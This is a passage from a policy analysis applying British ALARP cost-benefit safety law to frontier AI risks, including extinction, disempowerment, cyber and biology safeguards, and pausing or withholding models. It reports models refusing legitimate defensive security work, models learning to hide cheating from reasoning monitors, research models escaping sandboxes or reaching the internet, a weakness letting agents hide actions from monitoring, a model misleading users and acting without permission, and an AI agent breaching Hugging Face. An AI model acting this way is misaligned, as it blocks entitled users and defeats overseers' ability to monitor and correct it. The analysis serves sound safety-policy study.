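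The claim is more plausible if the harm is finite. At £2 million per life, the lives of everyone now alive are worth about £16 quadrillion. Multiplying that sum by a small enough probability reduces it to almost nothing, so ALARP then does provide a stopping point.

The estimated loss could again become infinite if the analyst counted all future generations. British appraisal practice addresses this by discounting, which gives less weight to effects further in the future. HM Treasury discounts effects on life and health at 1.5% a year. At that rate, a benefit that recurred every year forever would be worth only about 67 times its value in a single year. Discounting will not satisfy anyone who thinks a death in 500 years matters as much as a death today. HSE also advises caution where a measure looks unnecessary only because its effects are discounted over more than 50 years.

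ALARP also sets an upper limit on risk that applies before anyone weighs costs, as Koessler and colleagues find in many industries. Under HSE's checklist, a cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk. If the chance of extinction were 1% over a decade, everyone would face a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000, ten times HSE's upper limit for a member of the public. Barring exceptional reasons, the developer could not defend that risk by showing that further safeguards were too expensive.

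A one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction is on the boundary of what HSE calls broadly acceptable, yet eliminating that chance is worth £16.4 billion a year. HSE did not design its individual risk limits for a hazard that would kill everyone at once, so a regulator would need a separate, much lower limit for extinction.

### Counting the same concern twice

The calculated benefit of preventing extinction is already larger than for any other accident because more people would die. Raising the disproportion factor above 10 for the same reason would count those deaths twice.

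HSE gives two reasons, beyond the number of deaths, for letting the factor rise with the risk. It believes that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one person each. The expected deaths are the same in both cases, so any allowance for this aversion has to be made separately. HSE also says that a higher factor partly compensates for imprecise estimates, because a mistake about a large risk can lead to many more deaths than a mistake about a small one.

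Either reason can still lead to double counting if the analyst has already dealt with the concern. A developer that used the highest plausible probability of disaster has allowed for uncertainty in the benefit, so choosing a factor of 10 for the same uncertainty would count it twice. HSE sometimes includes a special concern in the benefit itself, as when its checklist doubles the value of preventing a death from cancer.

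A sum of present lives leaves out the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. An analyst could add a value for future people to the benefit or raise the disproportion factor to represent them, but should not do both. Adding the value is better because others can see and challenge it, while a factor of 50 does not show what it includes. For extinction, the choice makes little practical difference, because raising the factor from 10 to 50 changes the limit on cost only as much as a fivefold increase in the probability would, and disagreement about that probability is much larger.

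### Disempowerment without deaths

AI systems might take permanent control of governments and economies without killing anyone, leaving people unable to decide anything important about their future. Feakins and colleagues treat this as comparable to extinction, but under HSE's method the value of preventing it could be close to zero because no one would die.

HSE limits the assessment to harms the relevant law covers, which under the 1974 Act are risks to health, safety and welfare. The benefits on its checklist are mainly the prevention of deaths, injuries and illnesses, but also include preventing environmental damage, where relevant, and avoiding emergency measures such as evacuation. A loss of political freedom that left people healthy would not count.

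HM Treasury's wellbeing year could fill part of the gap. It is a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. Suppose, for illustration, that each wellbeing year is worth £10,000 and that disempowerment would lower the life satisfaction of everyone alive by one point for 50 years. Cutting the yearly chance of disempowerment by one in a million would then be worth about £4 billion before discounting, which is a quarter of the figure for extinction but still enough to make a £100 million safeguard compulsory.

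The one-point loss is a guess that would be hard to improve through research. Analysts derive wellbeing values from statistical links between life satisfaction and experiences such as unemployment, but nobody has lived through permanent rule by machines. The measure could also miss what is wrong with disempowerment, because reported satisfaction might stay the same or even rise if the machines kept people comfortable. The loss of control would then count as harmless or beneficial in the calculation.

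HM Treasury accepts that some effects, such as those on national security, have no reliable price. Analysts of defence spending usually fix the protection they want and look for the cheapest way to get it. A regulator could treat disempowerment similarly, by deciding how much human control developers must preserve and then comparing the costs of different ways to preserve it. Gross disproportion would then matter little, because the regulator would have chosen the level of protection before anyone considered the cost.

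### Jones's estimate of what society should spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how much of its income a society should give up to lower the chance that AI kills everyone, assuming that development goes ahead. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

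In his model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk. After a period of about ten years, humanity either goes extinct or survives, and the survivors enjoy the rest of their lives. More spending means less consumption now but a better chance of a future. The person should keep spending until another dollar of consumption is worth as much as the extra safety it could buy. This leads to a short formula:

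share spent ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is expressed as a multiple of yearly consumption. American agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million, which is about 180 times average yearly consumption of $56,000. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

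The full model allows for diminishing returns:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, *x* is the amount spent, φ is the share of the risk that spending can remove, and α describes how quickly spending removes it. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% over the decade and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would achieve half of that possible reduction. The baseline case gives no weight to future generations.

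On these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The answer changes considerably with the inputs:

| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 0.1% | 0% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
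| A year's GDP achieves 20% of the possible reduction | 7.2% |
| Future people count, in numbers equal to the present population | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the main inputs at random. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from none to all, and the value of preventing a death from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations, but zero in a third of them, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

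The average depends heavily on the ranges Jones chose. He treated every value within them as equally likely, for lack of better evidence. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10%, average spending rose to 20.7%. The least certain input may be the effectiveness of spending, since nobody has measured how much an extra billion dollars of safety research lowers the chance of extinction. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly how much to spend, only that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He put it at at least 1% of American GDP, which is over $310 billion a year.

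Jones's estimate is for a whole society and does not translate directly into a duty on one company. It also uses ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with no bias towards safety, so the British test could require spending that Jones finds not worthwhile. With an initial risk of 0.1%, for example, his approximation implies that the first dollar spent buys about 30 cents' worth of safety. The cost is a little over 3 times the benefit, so a test that required spending up to 10 times the benefit would make that dollar compulsory.

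### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

If extinction is bad enough, a critic can justify almost any safeguard by claiming that it slightly lowers the chance of extinction. At a disproportion factor of 10, a measure costing £100 million a year needs to lower that chance by only about 1 in 1.6 billion to be justified. No experiment could show whether it does. A regulator that accepted such claims could keep requiring expensive measures without evidence that they worked.

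Physicists faced a version of this problem when some people feared that experiments at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State might destroy the Earth. Adrian Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000) considers requiring the yearly chance of catastrophe to be far below one in a million billion. Kent acknowledges that this limit would be too strict under some forms of cost-benefit analysis, because the experiments had scientific value. He also considers the complaint that such caution would make progress impossible, and replies that avoiding risk does have drawbacks, which people have to accept as a fact of life.

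If only people now alive are counted, eliminating a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10¹⁵ would be worth about £16 a year, or £160 with a disproportion factor of 10. Even a vast harm therefore does not justify unlimited spending if its value is finite and its probability is small enough. To justify a large sum at such odds, an analyst would have to give great weight to people who do not yet exist.

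Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, often argue that the number of possible future people makes preventing extinction overwhelmingly important. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that this argument would require governments to reduce the risk even at extreme cost to the present generation, and that a democratic government cannot base its policy on it. They maintain that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now. Jones's results support this claim, provided that the risk is not much below 1% and money can reduce it.

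Price defends a principle that sounds more demanding: the greater the possible damage, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper bound for a threat to the human species. If that were the yearly chance, eliminating the risk would still be worth £1.6 billion a year. But Price's principle concerns which risks deserve serious attention, so a developer can accept that it must investigate a remote danger without having to buy every product claimed to reduce it.

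British law also limits which dangers a company has to consider. HSE expects duty-holders to deal with reasonably foreseeable causes of harm, but it considers the consequences when deciding whether to include an unlikely event such as an earthquake. A model helping to spread an engineered disease is foreseeable, because developers already test for the abilities involved. A catastrophe is probably not foreseeable if nobody can describe a sequence of causes that would lead to it.

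The same requirement should apply to the safeguard. The £36 million figure for the classifiers came from a series of steps, from the number of attacks to the share of the model's help that the classifiers stopped, and an inspector could dispute each one. Someone who wants a developer to spend £100 million on reducing the chance of extinction should be able to set out a similar series, even if some of the numbers are guesses. If nobody can estimate the reduction to within a factor of a thousand, the calculation cannot settle the case, and the developer and the regulator would have to base their decision on the engineering.

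## Checking whether a safeguard raises another risk

The £36 million benefit of the hypothetical classifiers does not account for any harm they might cause. A classifier that blocks dangerous requests can also block people who are trying to prevent harm. HSE excludes blocked users' wasted time from the cost, but it counts any added danger. If a hospital's patients are less safe because its security staff could not get help, that risk reduces the safeguard's benefit.

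### HSE's two rules

When a safeguard moves risk from one group to another within the same hazard, HSE's rule is that the employer deducts the added risk to the second group from the benefit to the first. HSE gives the example of an extractor that pumps fumes out of a workplace, which reduces the workers' exposure but increases the public's.

A different rule applies when the safeguard creates a risk from another hazard. Scaffold fans protect the public from falling objects, but scaffolders may fall while putting them up. The contractor must install the fans and also reduce the risk of falls to ALARP. It should leave the fans out only if, with both risks properly controlled, the risk of falls is still greater than the risk from falling objects.

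The choice of rule can decide whether a developer must install a safeguard. Suppose the hypothetical classifiers, which cost £100 million a year, also caused £30 million of harm a year. If that harm came from the same hazard, the benefit would fall from £36 million to £6 million, and the ratio of cost to benefit would rise from 2.8 to 16.7. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer could refuse to install them. If the harm came from a different hazard, the ratio would stay at 2.8. The developer would have to install the classifiers, because the £30 million of harm is less than the £36 million benefit, and would also have to reduce the new risk.

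HSE does not say how broadly to define a hazard. Fumes and falls are easy to tell apart, but the boundaries between AI hazards are less clear.

| Safeguard | New risk | Same hazard? | Who gains | Who bears the new risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing cybersecurity requests | Defenders lose help during an attack | Yes | Targets of attackers who would have used the model | People who depend on the defenders' systems |
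| Refusing biology requests | Slower work on vaccines and safety | Only for deliberately caused disease | Possible victims of an attack | Patients and victims of later outbreaks |
| Penalising bad reasoning in training | The model hides its plans from monitors | Yes | People whom open misbehaviour would have harmed | Everyone who relies on the monitoring |
| Restricting access to a few organisations | Others stay exposed, and the few gain power | Yes for exposure, no for power | Possible victims of misuse, and the chosen organisations | Everyone without access |

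### Cybersecurity refusals that stop defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 real requests from an American competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Models refused 43.8% of requests for help with hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. They refused requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. They were also more likely to refuse users who said they had authority to do the work.

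Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, summarises the same research and reports no refusals for log analysis, a defensive task that seldom requires attack vocabulary. This suggests the models were reacting more to words than to purpose. But the competition does not show how many attacks succeeded because a model refused to help, and the developer needs that number for the deduction.

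In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff tried to analyse the attacker's commands with commercial frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own servers and used it to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The refusals therefore caused some delay but did not stop the investigation. Hugging Face added that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

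Both the attacks that the refusals prevent and the attacks that they make harder to stop are cyberattacks, so the fumes rule applies. A developer could estimate the deduction as follows:

added harm = serious incidents × share of defenders with no adequate substitute × extra damage per incident

Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 1,000 incidents a year and 5% of them each cause £200,000 of extra damage. The deduction is then £10 million. At a disproportion factor of 10, this lowers the maximum the developer must spend on the safeguard by £100 million. Hugging Face would add little to the extra damage because it had a substitute and the skill to run it, but a small hospital might have neither.

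### Vetted access for defenders

A developer can reduce this harm by giving defenders it has vetted a less restricted model. HSE expects the duty-holder to choose the combination of measures that leaves the lowest residual risk, so the developer should consider this option before counting the harm to defenders against the classifiers and rejecting them.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI run cyber access programs for verified professionals. According to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, anyone can use its general models to review code, find flaws in their own software or sort through security alerts. Classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and exploit testing, but professionals who need to do this work can apply to its Cyber Verification Program. In April, *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (Tarre, 2026) reported that OpenAI was opening its program to thousands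 of individuals and hundreds of teams.

The checks take time, and an attack may come first. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme only after the break-in. SBS's *해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해"*, a Korean news report, says that AI models helped the makers of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, investigate an intrusion until the investigation reached code that might be malicious, and then refused. OpenCode later gained access to OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. Such programmes therefore reduce the deduction mainly for organisations that enrol before they need help.

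Approval does not end the refusals either. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), from a Ukrainian news site, reports complaints that the same request from a verified user may get a full answer one day and a refusal another. This matters because defenders can hardly confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it, according to Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group.

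Vetting also creates a risk, because a criminal who steals a vetted account gets the less restricted model. This is the same hazard the vetting is meant to reduce, so the developer has to subtract it from the programme's benefit. OpenAI has tried to limit this risk in its Daybreak programme. The National CIO Review's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* describes identity checks, monitoring, and a requirement for individual participants to use hardware security keys from September 2026.

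The defenders with no substitute are often the ones who can least afford access. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support. Mboizi (2026), in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*, says the scheme gives priority to groups such as water and electricity suppliers, local governments and community banks. If the scheme reaches them, it should reduce the 5% share in the estimate above. But the commitment is recent, and a promise of access is not evidence that a small water company has staff who can use it.

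### Biology refusals that hinder research

Safeguards that send professional biology requests to a weaker model, like those on Claude Fable 5, could slow a team designing a vaccine or a way to detect engineered viruses.

If the slowed research would protect people against a deliberately released disease, it addresses the same hazard as the classifiers, so the developer subtracts the deaths caused by the delay from the deaths the classifiers prevent. The hypothetical classifiers prevent 18 deaths a year, but at a disproportion factor of 10 they need to prevent only five to justify their cost. Slower research would therefore have to cause more than 13 deaths a year before the developer could reject the classifiers. At a factor of 3, two deaths would be enough. No one has measured how many deaths slower research would really cause, and it would be hard to trace a death to a question that a model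 declined to answer years earlier.

Delaying a malaria vaccine raises a different hazard from an attack, because malaria spreads without anyone intending it. Under the scaffold rule, the developer would keep the classifiers and reduce the harm to malaria research separately, for instance by giving vetted laboratories a less restricted model. It would remove the classifiers only if the remaining harm to research exceeded the risk of an attack.

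However, the developer probably has not transferred any risk to the malaria patient. In HSE's examples, the safety measure itself puts someone in danger. A refusal leaves the patient where she would be if the model did not exist, and HSE limits the assessment to risks that the duty-holder can control or mitigate. But the 18 deaths prevented are also calculated by comparison with an unprotected model that the developer has not released. If the developer counts the attacks that model would assist, it should also count the cures.

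HSE usually starts from the present situation. Measured from there, tightening the classifiers on a model that researchers already rely on takes away some of the use they had. For a plant that has not been built, HSE starts from a design known to be reasonably practicable, such as one that follows good practice. Frontier AI has no recognised good practice on which to base such a design, so HSE's guidance does not settle the starting point for a new model.

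### Training a model not to show bad reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other models to check this reasoning for signs of cheating or deception. A developer might also penalise the model during training whenever such signs appear. This could teach the model to stop cheating or deceiving, or to keep doing so without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

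Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported both responses in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), which used coding tasks that a model could pass by cheating. A limited amount of this training improved the model's behaviour, but with too much, the model learned to hide its intentions and still cheated at a significant rate. Feakins and colleagues include obfuscated reasoning among the risks managers should consider before developing a new kind of model.

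The hazard both before and after the training is a model that acts against its developer's wishes. The developer should therefore subtract the misbehaviour that monitors will now miss from the misbehaviour that the training removes. An employer can measure fumes in the street as easily as in the workshop, but the training may make the monitor less reliable. If the monitor finds 90% fewer bad plans, the developer cannot tell from that figure whether the model has stopped making them or has learned to hide them.

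To tell the two apart, the developer needs evidence that does not depend on the written reasoning, such as how often the model cheats on tasks where people can check the result. Without that evidence, it cannot justify claiming a benefit. It could instead preserve the warning signs by leaving the reasoning unpenalised and using the monitor to stop harmful actions.

In a milder example from Feakins and colleagues, training on human ratings makes harmful answers less likely but can make a model more sycophantic. They say the developer may choose to accept that risk. HSE's rule is stricter if sycophancy is a separate hazard that can injure people, because the developer must first reduce the risk to ALARP and may accept only what remains.

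### Restricting a model to a few organisations

A developer may decide that its most capable model is too dangerous for general use and offer it only to selected organisations. Even a vetted-access programme does this to some extent. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards* describes three levels of access. Organisations on the company's enterprise plan or developer platform can apply for any of them, while subscribers to its individual and team plans are eligible for only one, called Defense Access. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes partner companies that use restricted models on behalf of customers, who depend on the partners for the work because they don't get access themselves.

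After the attack on Hugging Face, its co-founder Clement Delangue complained that all defenders needed powerful models, "not just a few selected ones". Restricting access to a model prevents misuse, but the exposure of defenders left without it belongs to the same hazard. An AI developer can use HSE's guidance for hazardous installations to decide how much of that exposure to count. When a site replaces a bulk tank with drums, the neighbours are safer but the workers who change the drums are at greater risk. HSE counts that added risk only as far as the operator controls it. The developer controls whom it admits, so it should count the added risk to the defenders it turns away, but it has much less control over defenders that never apply.

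A different hazard is that the selected organisations could use the power they gain to dominate markets or, at the extreme, governments. As with disempowerment, a developer following HSE's rules could leave this hazard out unless it threatened people's safety.

If a regulator included concentrated power, the scaffold rule would require the regulator to compare that risk with the risk of misuse, after the developer had done what it reasonably could about both. There is little evidence for making that comparison. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues thought that, with cost-effective precautions in place, the two risks were about equally likely to end in catastrophe, but Saeri and colleagues did not ask them how much restricting a model would change either risk.

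When serious harm is plausible and the evidence is too weak for cost-benefit analysis to rule out a safeguard, HSE's inspectors usually lean towards requiring it. This precautionary approach works when the only argument against a measure is its cost. But restricting access and widening it could each plausibly lead to a catastrophe, so precaution supports both. A regulator might prefer the choice that is easier to reverse. At first this favours restriction, because a developer can admit more organisations later but cannot undo an attack. This argument for restriction weakens if the selected organisations become powerful enough to keep everyone else out.

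### Using side effects as an excuse

A developer that wants to avoid an expensive safeguard has an incentive to exaggerate the safeguard's side effects. It also gains from describing them as part of the same hazard, because every £1 million it deducts from the safeguard's benefit lowers its spending limit by several million. If it defined the hazard as broadly as "misuse of the model" or "disease", almost any side effect would fall under the fumes rule.

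HSE's other rules make this harder. HSE requires the duty-holder to count all of a measure's benefits, including reductions in risks it was not meant to address. A developer that counts delayed vaccines against its biological classifiers must also count any chemical attacks the classifiers prevent. When a company uses cost-benefit analysis to justify refusing a measure, HSE expects it to vary its assumptions and show whether the result changes. The developer in the first example would have to show the result with a side effect of £10 million instead of £30 million. The ratio then falls to 3.8, and at a disproportion factor of 10 the developer must install the classifiers.

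Some side effects also come from the developer's own poor design, such as when a classifier blocks a defender for using the word "exploit". HSE does not let cost-benefit analysis justify poor engineering, so the developer should have to show that it could not reasonably build a better classifier or give the defender vetted access before it cites the defender's losses as a reason to have no classifier.

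## Considering not training or not releasing the model

Never training a model eliminates its risk entirely, which no classifier or vetting scheme can do. Taken literally, HSE's preference for the lowest residual risk would make every company show that the cost of closing down is grossly disproportionate to the risk from its work. British safety law does not normally require this; in *Edwards*, the judges discussed how to secure a mine road rather than whether the Board should mine coal.

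### The essence of the business

HSE addresses the problem in its guidance on choosing between designs. If a company needed a particular design to achieve "the very essence or ethos of the business", HSE could not reject that design and so stop the business from going ahead. It could only ask how to reduce the design's risks to ALARP. HSE adds that this depends on the legal context and that such cases will be rare, because most businesses can achieve their essence in several ways. It applies similar reasoning to smaller choices, so it may have to accept a process with more dangerous components if safer ones cannot make the essential product.

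A company whose design is not essential has much less protection. HSE may reject its safety case, ask for a different option or use its enforcement powers to prevent further work.

Barring exceptional reasons, HSE's upper limit on risk applies even to essential activities, whatever the cost. Even with its classifiers, the hypothetical biological model adds 0.002 successful attacks a year, or one every 500 years, and each attack kills 1,000 people. That frequency is ten times what HSE regards as intolerable for an accident that kills 50 people at a major industrial site. A regulator that adopted the same limit for AI would have to bar the model's release if classifiers were its only safeguard, however important the model was to the business.

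### Closing the factory in *Latimer v AEC*

In *Latimer v AEC Ltd* (1953), the House of Lords considered whether an employer should have temporarily closed its factory after a rainstorm flooded it and left the floor slippery. The employer put down sawdust, but not enough for the whole floor, and Mr Latimer slipped on a bare patch. He won at trial but lost in the Court of Appeal and again in the Lords. Lord Porter pointed out that nobody else had slipped and thought it would have been "drastic" to shut the works. Lord Tucker and Lord Asquith, who had both decided *Edwards* four years earlier, agreed that the claim should fail.

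*Latimer* is of only limited help to an AI developer. Latimer's lawyers argued for closing the factory only after the witnesses had given evidence, so the Lords could not properly weigh the cost of closure against the danger. The danger was also only that someone might fall. Tucker had said in *Edwards* that cost carries less weight as the risk grows, so a measure that is drastic for a wet floor may be reasonable for a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

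A closure also costs less during planned downtime. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is the gap between two large training runs, when a delay leaves fewer expensive computers idle.

### What a frontier developer's business is

Whether withholding a model belongs on the list of measures depends on how the regulator defines the essence of the business. A developer would gain most from a narrow definition, such as "selling this particular model", because the regulator could then ask only for safer ways to release it. But if regulators accepted such definitions, any company could protect any product by calling it essential. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models in 2026 and went on selling others, which is good evidence that no single model is the essence of either business.

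Building frontier models in general is a more plausible definition. According to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, Anthropic said in its IPO prospectus that substantially all its revenue came from AI. Models less than six months old had brought in more than 80% of the previous quarter's revenue. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve its own successors, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. On this definition, a regulator could reject a single model or training run but not tell the company to give up frontier development.

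If the essence is selling AI services, the regulator could also consider whether the developer should stop training more capable models and sell the ones it has. Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, which worked on making AI systems do what people intend, thinks this is feasible. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he considers it unrealistic to shut a laboratory down, but thinks it could switch to building products and making models more reliable without making them more capable. Anthropic's revenue figures suggest that stopping would be very expensive while competitors kept improving their models.

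The word "ethos" could count against a developer that claims it must release a dangerous model. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* contrasts the company's mission to build AI for humanity's benefit with its warning that AI could pose existential risks. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. A company with that ethos would find it hard to argue that releasing an unsafe model was essential to it.

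The middle definition fits HSE's guidance best. Under it, the developer must still consider withholding or delaying any one model, but does not have to justify its own existence each time it applies the test. The developer would have to abandon frontier work only if the risk were above the upper limit.

### Options between release and abandonment

A developer can hold back part of what it planned, and each way of doing so removes a different part of the risk.

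| Option | Risk it removes | Risk that remains | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay training | Any risk from the new model during the delay | All later risk, unless the developer improves its safeguards meanwhile | Anthropic's next model |
| Use the model only inside the company | Misuse by the public | Theft, misuse by staff and loss of control | Further training on the base of GPT-6.1 Astra |
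| Limit the users | Misuse by people without access | Misuse by people with access, and harm to defenders without it | The first stage of GPT-6 Astra's release |
| Reduce the functions | Misuse of the blocked functions | Requests that evade the block | Advanced cyber tasks in GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI combined two of these options when it released GPT-6 Astra in September. The model went first to a limited number of organisations, and it refuses advanced cyber tasks such as writing working exploits. The Bulgarian news site Standart reports that OpenAI planned to relax these limits in stages for security professionals it had vetted. The company therefore gave up some cyber customers but kept the model's general sales.

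Restricting a model to internal use protects the public less than it appears to. Standart also reports that an internal research model, never intended for release, played a central role in July's attack on Hugging Face. Withholding a model from customers prevents them from misusing it but does not stop it from escaping its developer's control. A developer mainly worried about loss of control has to consider pausing training or restricting its own use of the model.

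Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, Amodei wants the law to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model for such research. He also wants regulators to be able to stop the training or deployment of a model that fails safety requirements, much as HSE can prevent work on an industrial design.

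### What developers held back in 2026

OpenAI paused training twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had stopped frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated system meant to contain it. The August pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning (training through rewards) for models OpenAI intended to release.

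In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, barred internet access during frontier training.

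These repairs are the best public evidence that a short pause can reduce risk, although most of it comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems separately earlier in the year. They found several other weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this when they reported in October.

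OpenAI also called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026). InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model misled users about what it had done more often than its predecessor, started tasks without permission, and tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

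OpenAI expected to recover some of what it had spent. It planned to train new models on the same base and to investigate what had caused the problems. The sacrifice was therefore mainly lost or postponed sales and extra work, which is much less than the full cost of developing a model.

Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer. On 30 November it went further, moving the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It also postponed the general release of some frontier models until it could better detect and prevent misuse. Amodei described the training delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident. Anthropic was moving well over 100 technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring, while its smaller research projects continued. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay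 for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the company's progress on safety and security by January.

Neither company has published what these measures cost, though Amodei called Anthropic's delays costly. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. Anthropic kept selling its existing models, so the training delay should cost it much less than that, unless many customers leave for good.

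Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can confirm the new one. It accepts that Anthropic probably did move the date, since the company's October prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the day of the November announcement, but the newsletter acknowledges that index funds were buying them that day, so the rise does not show that investors thought the delay was free. It also quotes Amodei's October account of a larger sacrifice, in which Anthropic kept Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months.

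Given these examples, a developer would struggle to argue that a two-week training pause or a six-week delay is impracticable. The evidence that longer pauses are practicable is much weaker, because the companies chose when to stop and for how long, and they had every reason to choose measures they could bear.

### When the cost test would require withholding

Withholding the hypothetical biological model would prevent the two deaths a year that it still adds with its classifiers working. At £2 million per death, preventing them is worth £4 million a year. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to withhold the model only if doing so cost less than £40 million a year. A company that spends £2 billion a year on computation for its users would probably lose far more. It could therefore release the model, unless an absolute limit applied.

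Without the classifiers, the model adds 20 deaths a year and the limit rises to £400 million. The classifiers cost only £100 million and remove most of the risk. A developer that would lose more than £400 million by withholding the model must therefore install them, and may then release it.

The result is very different if release could contribute to human extinction. Suppose that the model earns a profit of £1 billion a year. At a factor of 10, the developer would have to withhold it if releasing it raised the yearly chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 164 million:

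£1 billion ÷ (10 × £16.4 quadrillion) ≈ 1 in 164 million

The £16.4 quadrillion is the value of all 8.2 billion present lives at £2 million each. Nobody can measure a change in probability that small, so a regulator would have to rely on evidence about the model's behaviour, such as the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

A developer that delays a release gives up only some of the income, because it may still release the model, but it also prevents less harm. Most of the benefit depends on what the developer does with the time. OpenAI used its 11-day delay to make repairs that an inspector could examine. A developer that only waited would have avoided 11 days of risk and then faced the same risk as before.

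### Bostrom's case for limiting delay

A delay may also postpone medical advances. About 170,000 people die every day, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that AI far more capable than people could prevent many of these deaths by curing disease and slowing ageing. Bostrom, a philosopher, compares humanity to a patient with serious heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. Waiting for a better surgeon makes the operation safer, but the patient may die first.

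Bostrom's simplest model considers only people now alive. Without superintelligence, they have an average of 40 years left. If it succeeds, he assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, or about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching it now increases life expectancy when:

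(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

On these assumptions, launching lengthens people's lives on average even if the chance of extinction is as high as 97%. Bostrom then allows the risk to fall over time as safety research advances. If the initial risk is low, the best choice is usually to launch immediately. If it is higher, the best delay is usually less than ten years. The delay is longest when safety progress is fairly slow but still worth waiting for. It is shorter when progress is rapid, because the risk soon falls, and often when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Giving less weight to years of life in the distant future favours a longer wait.

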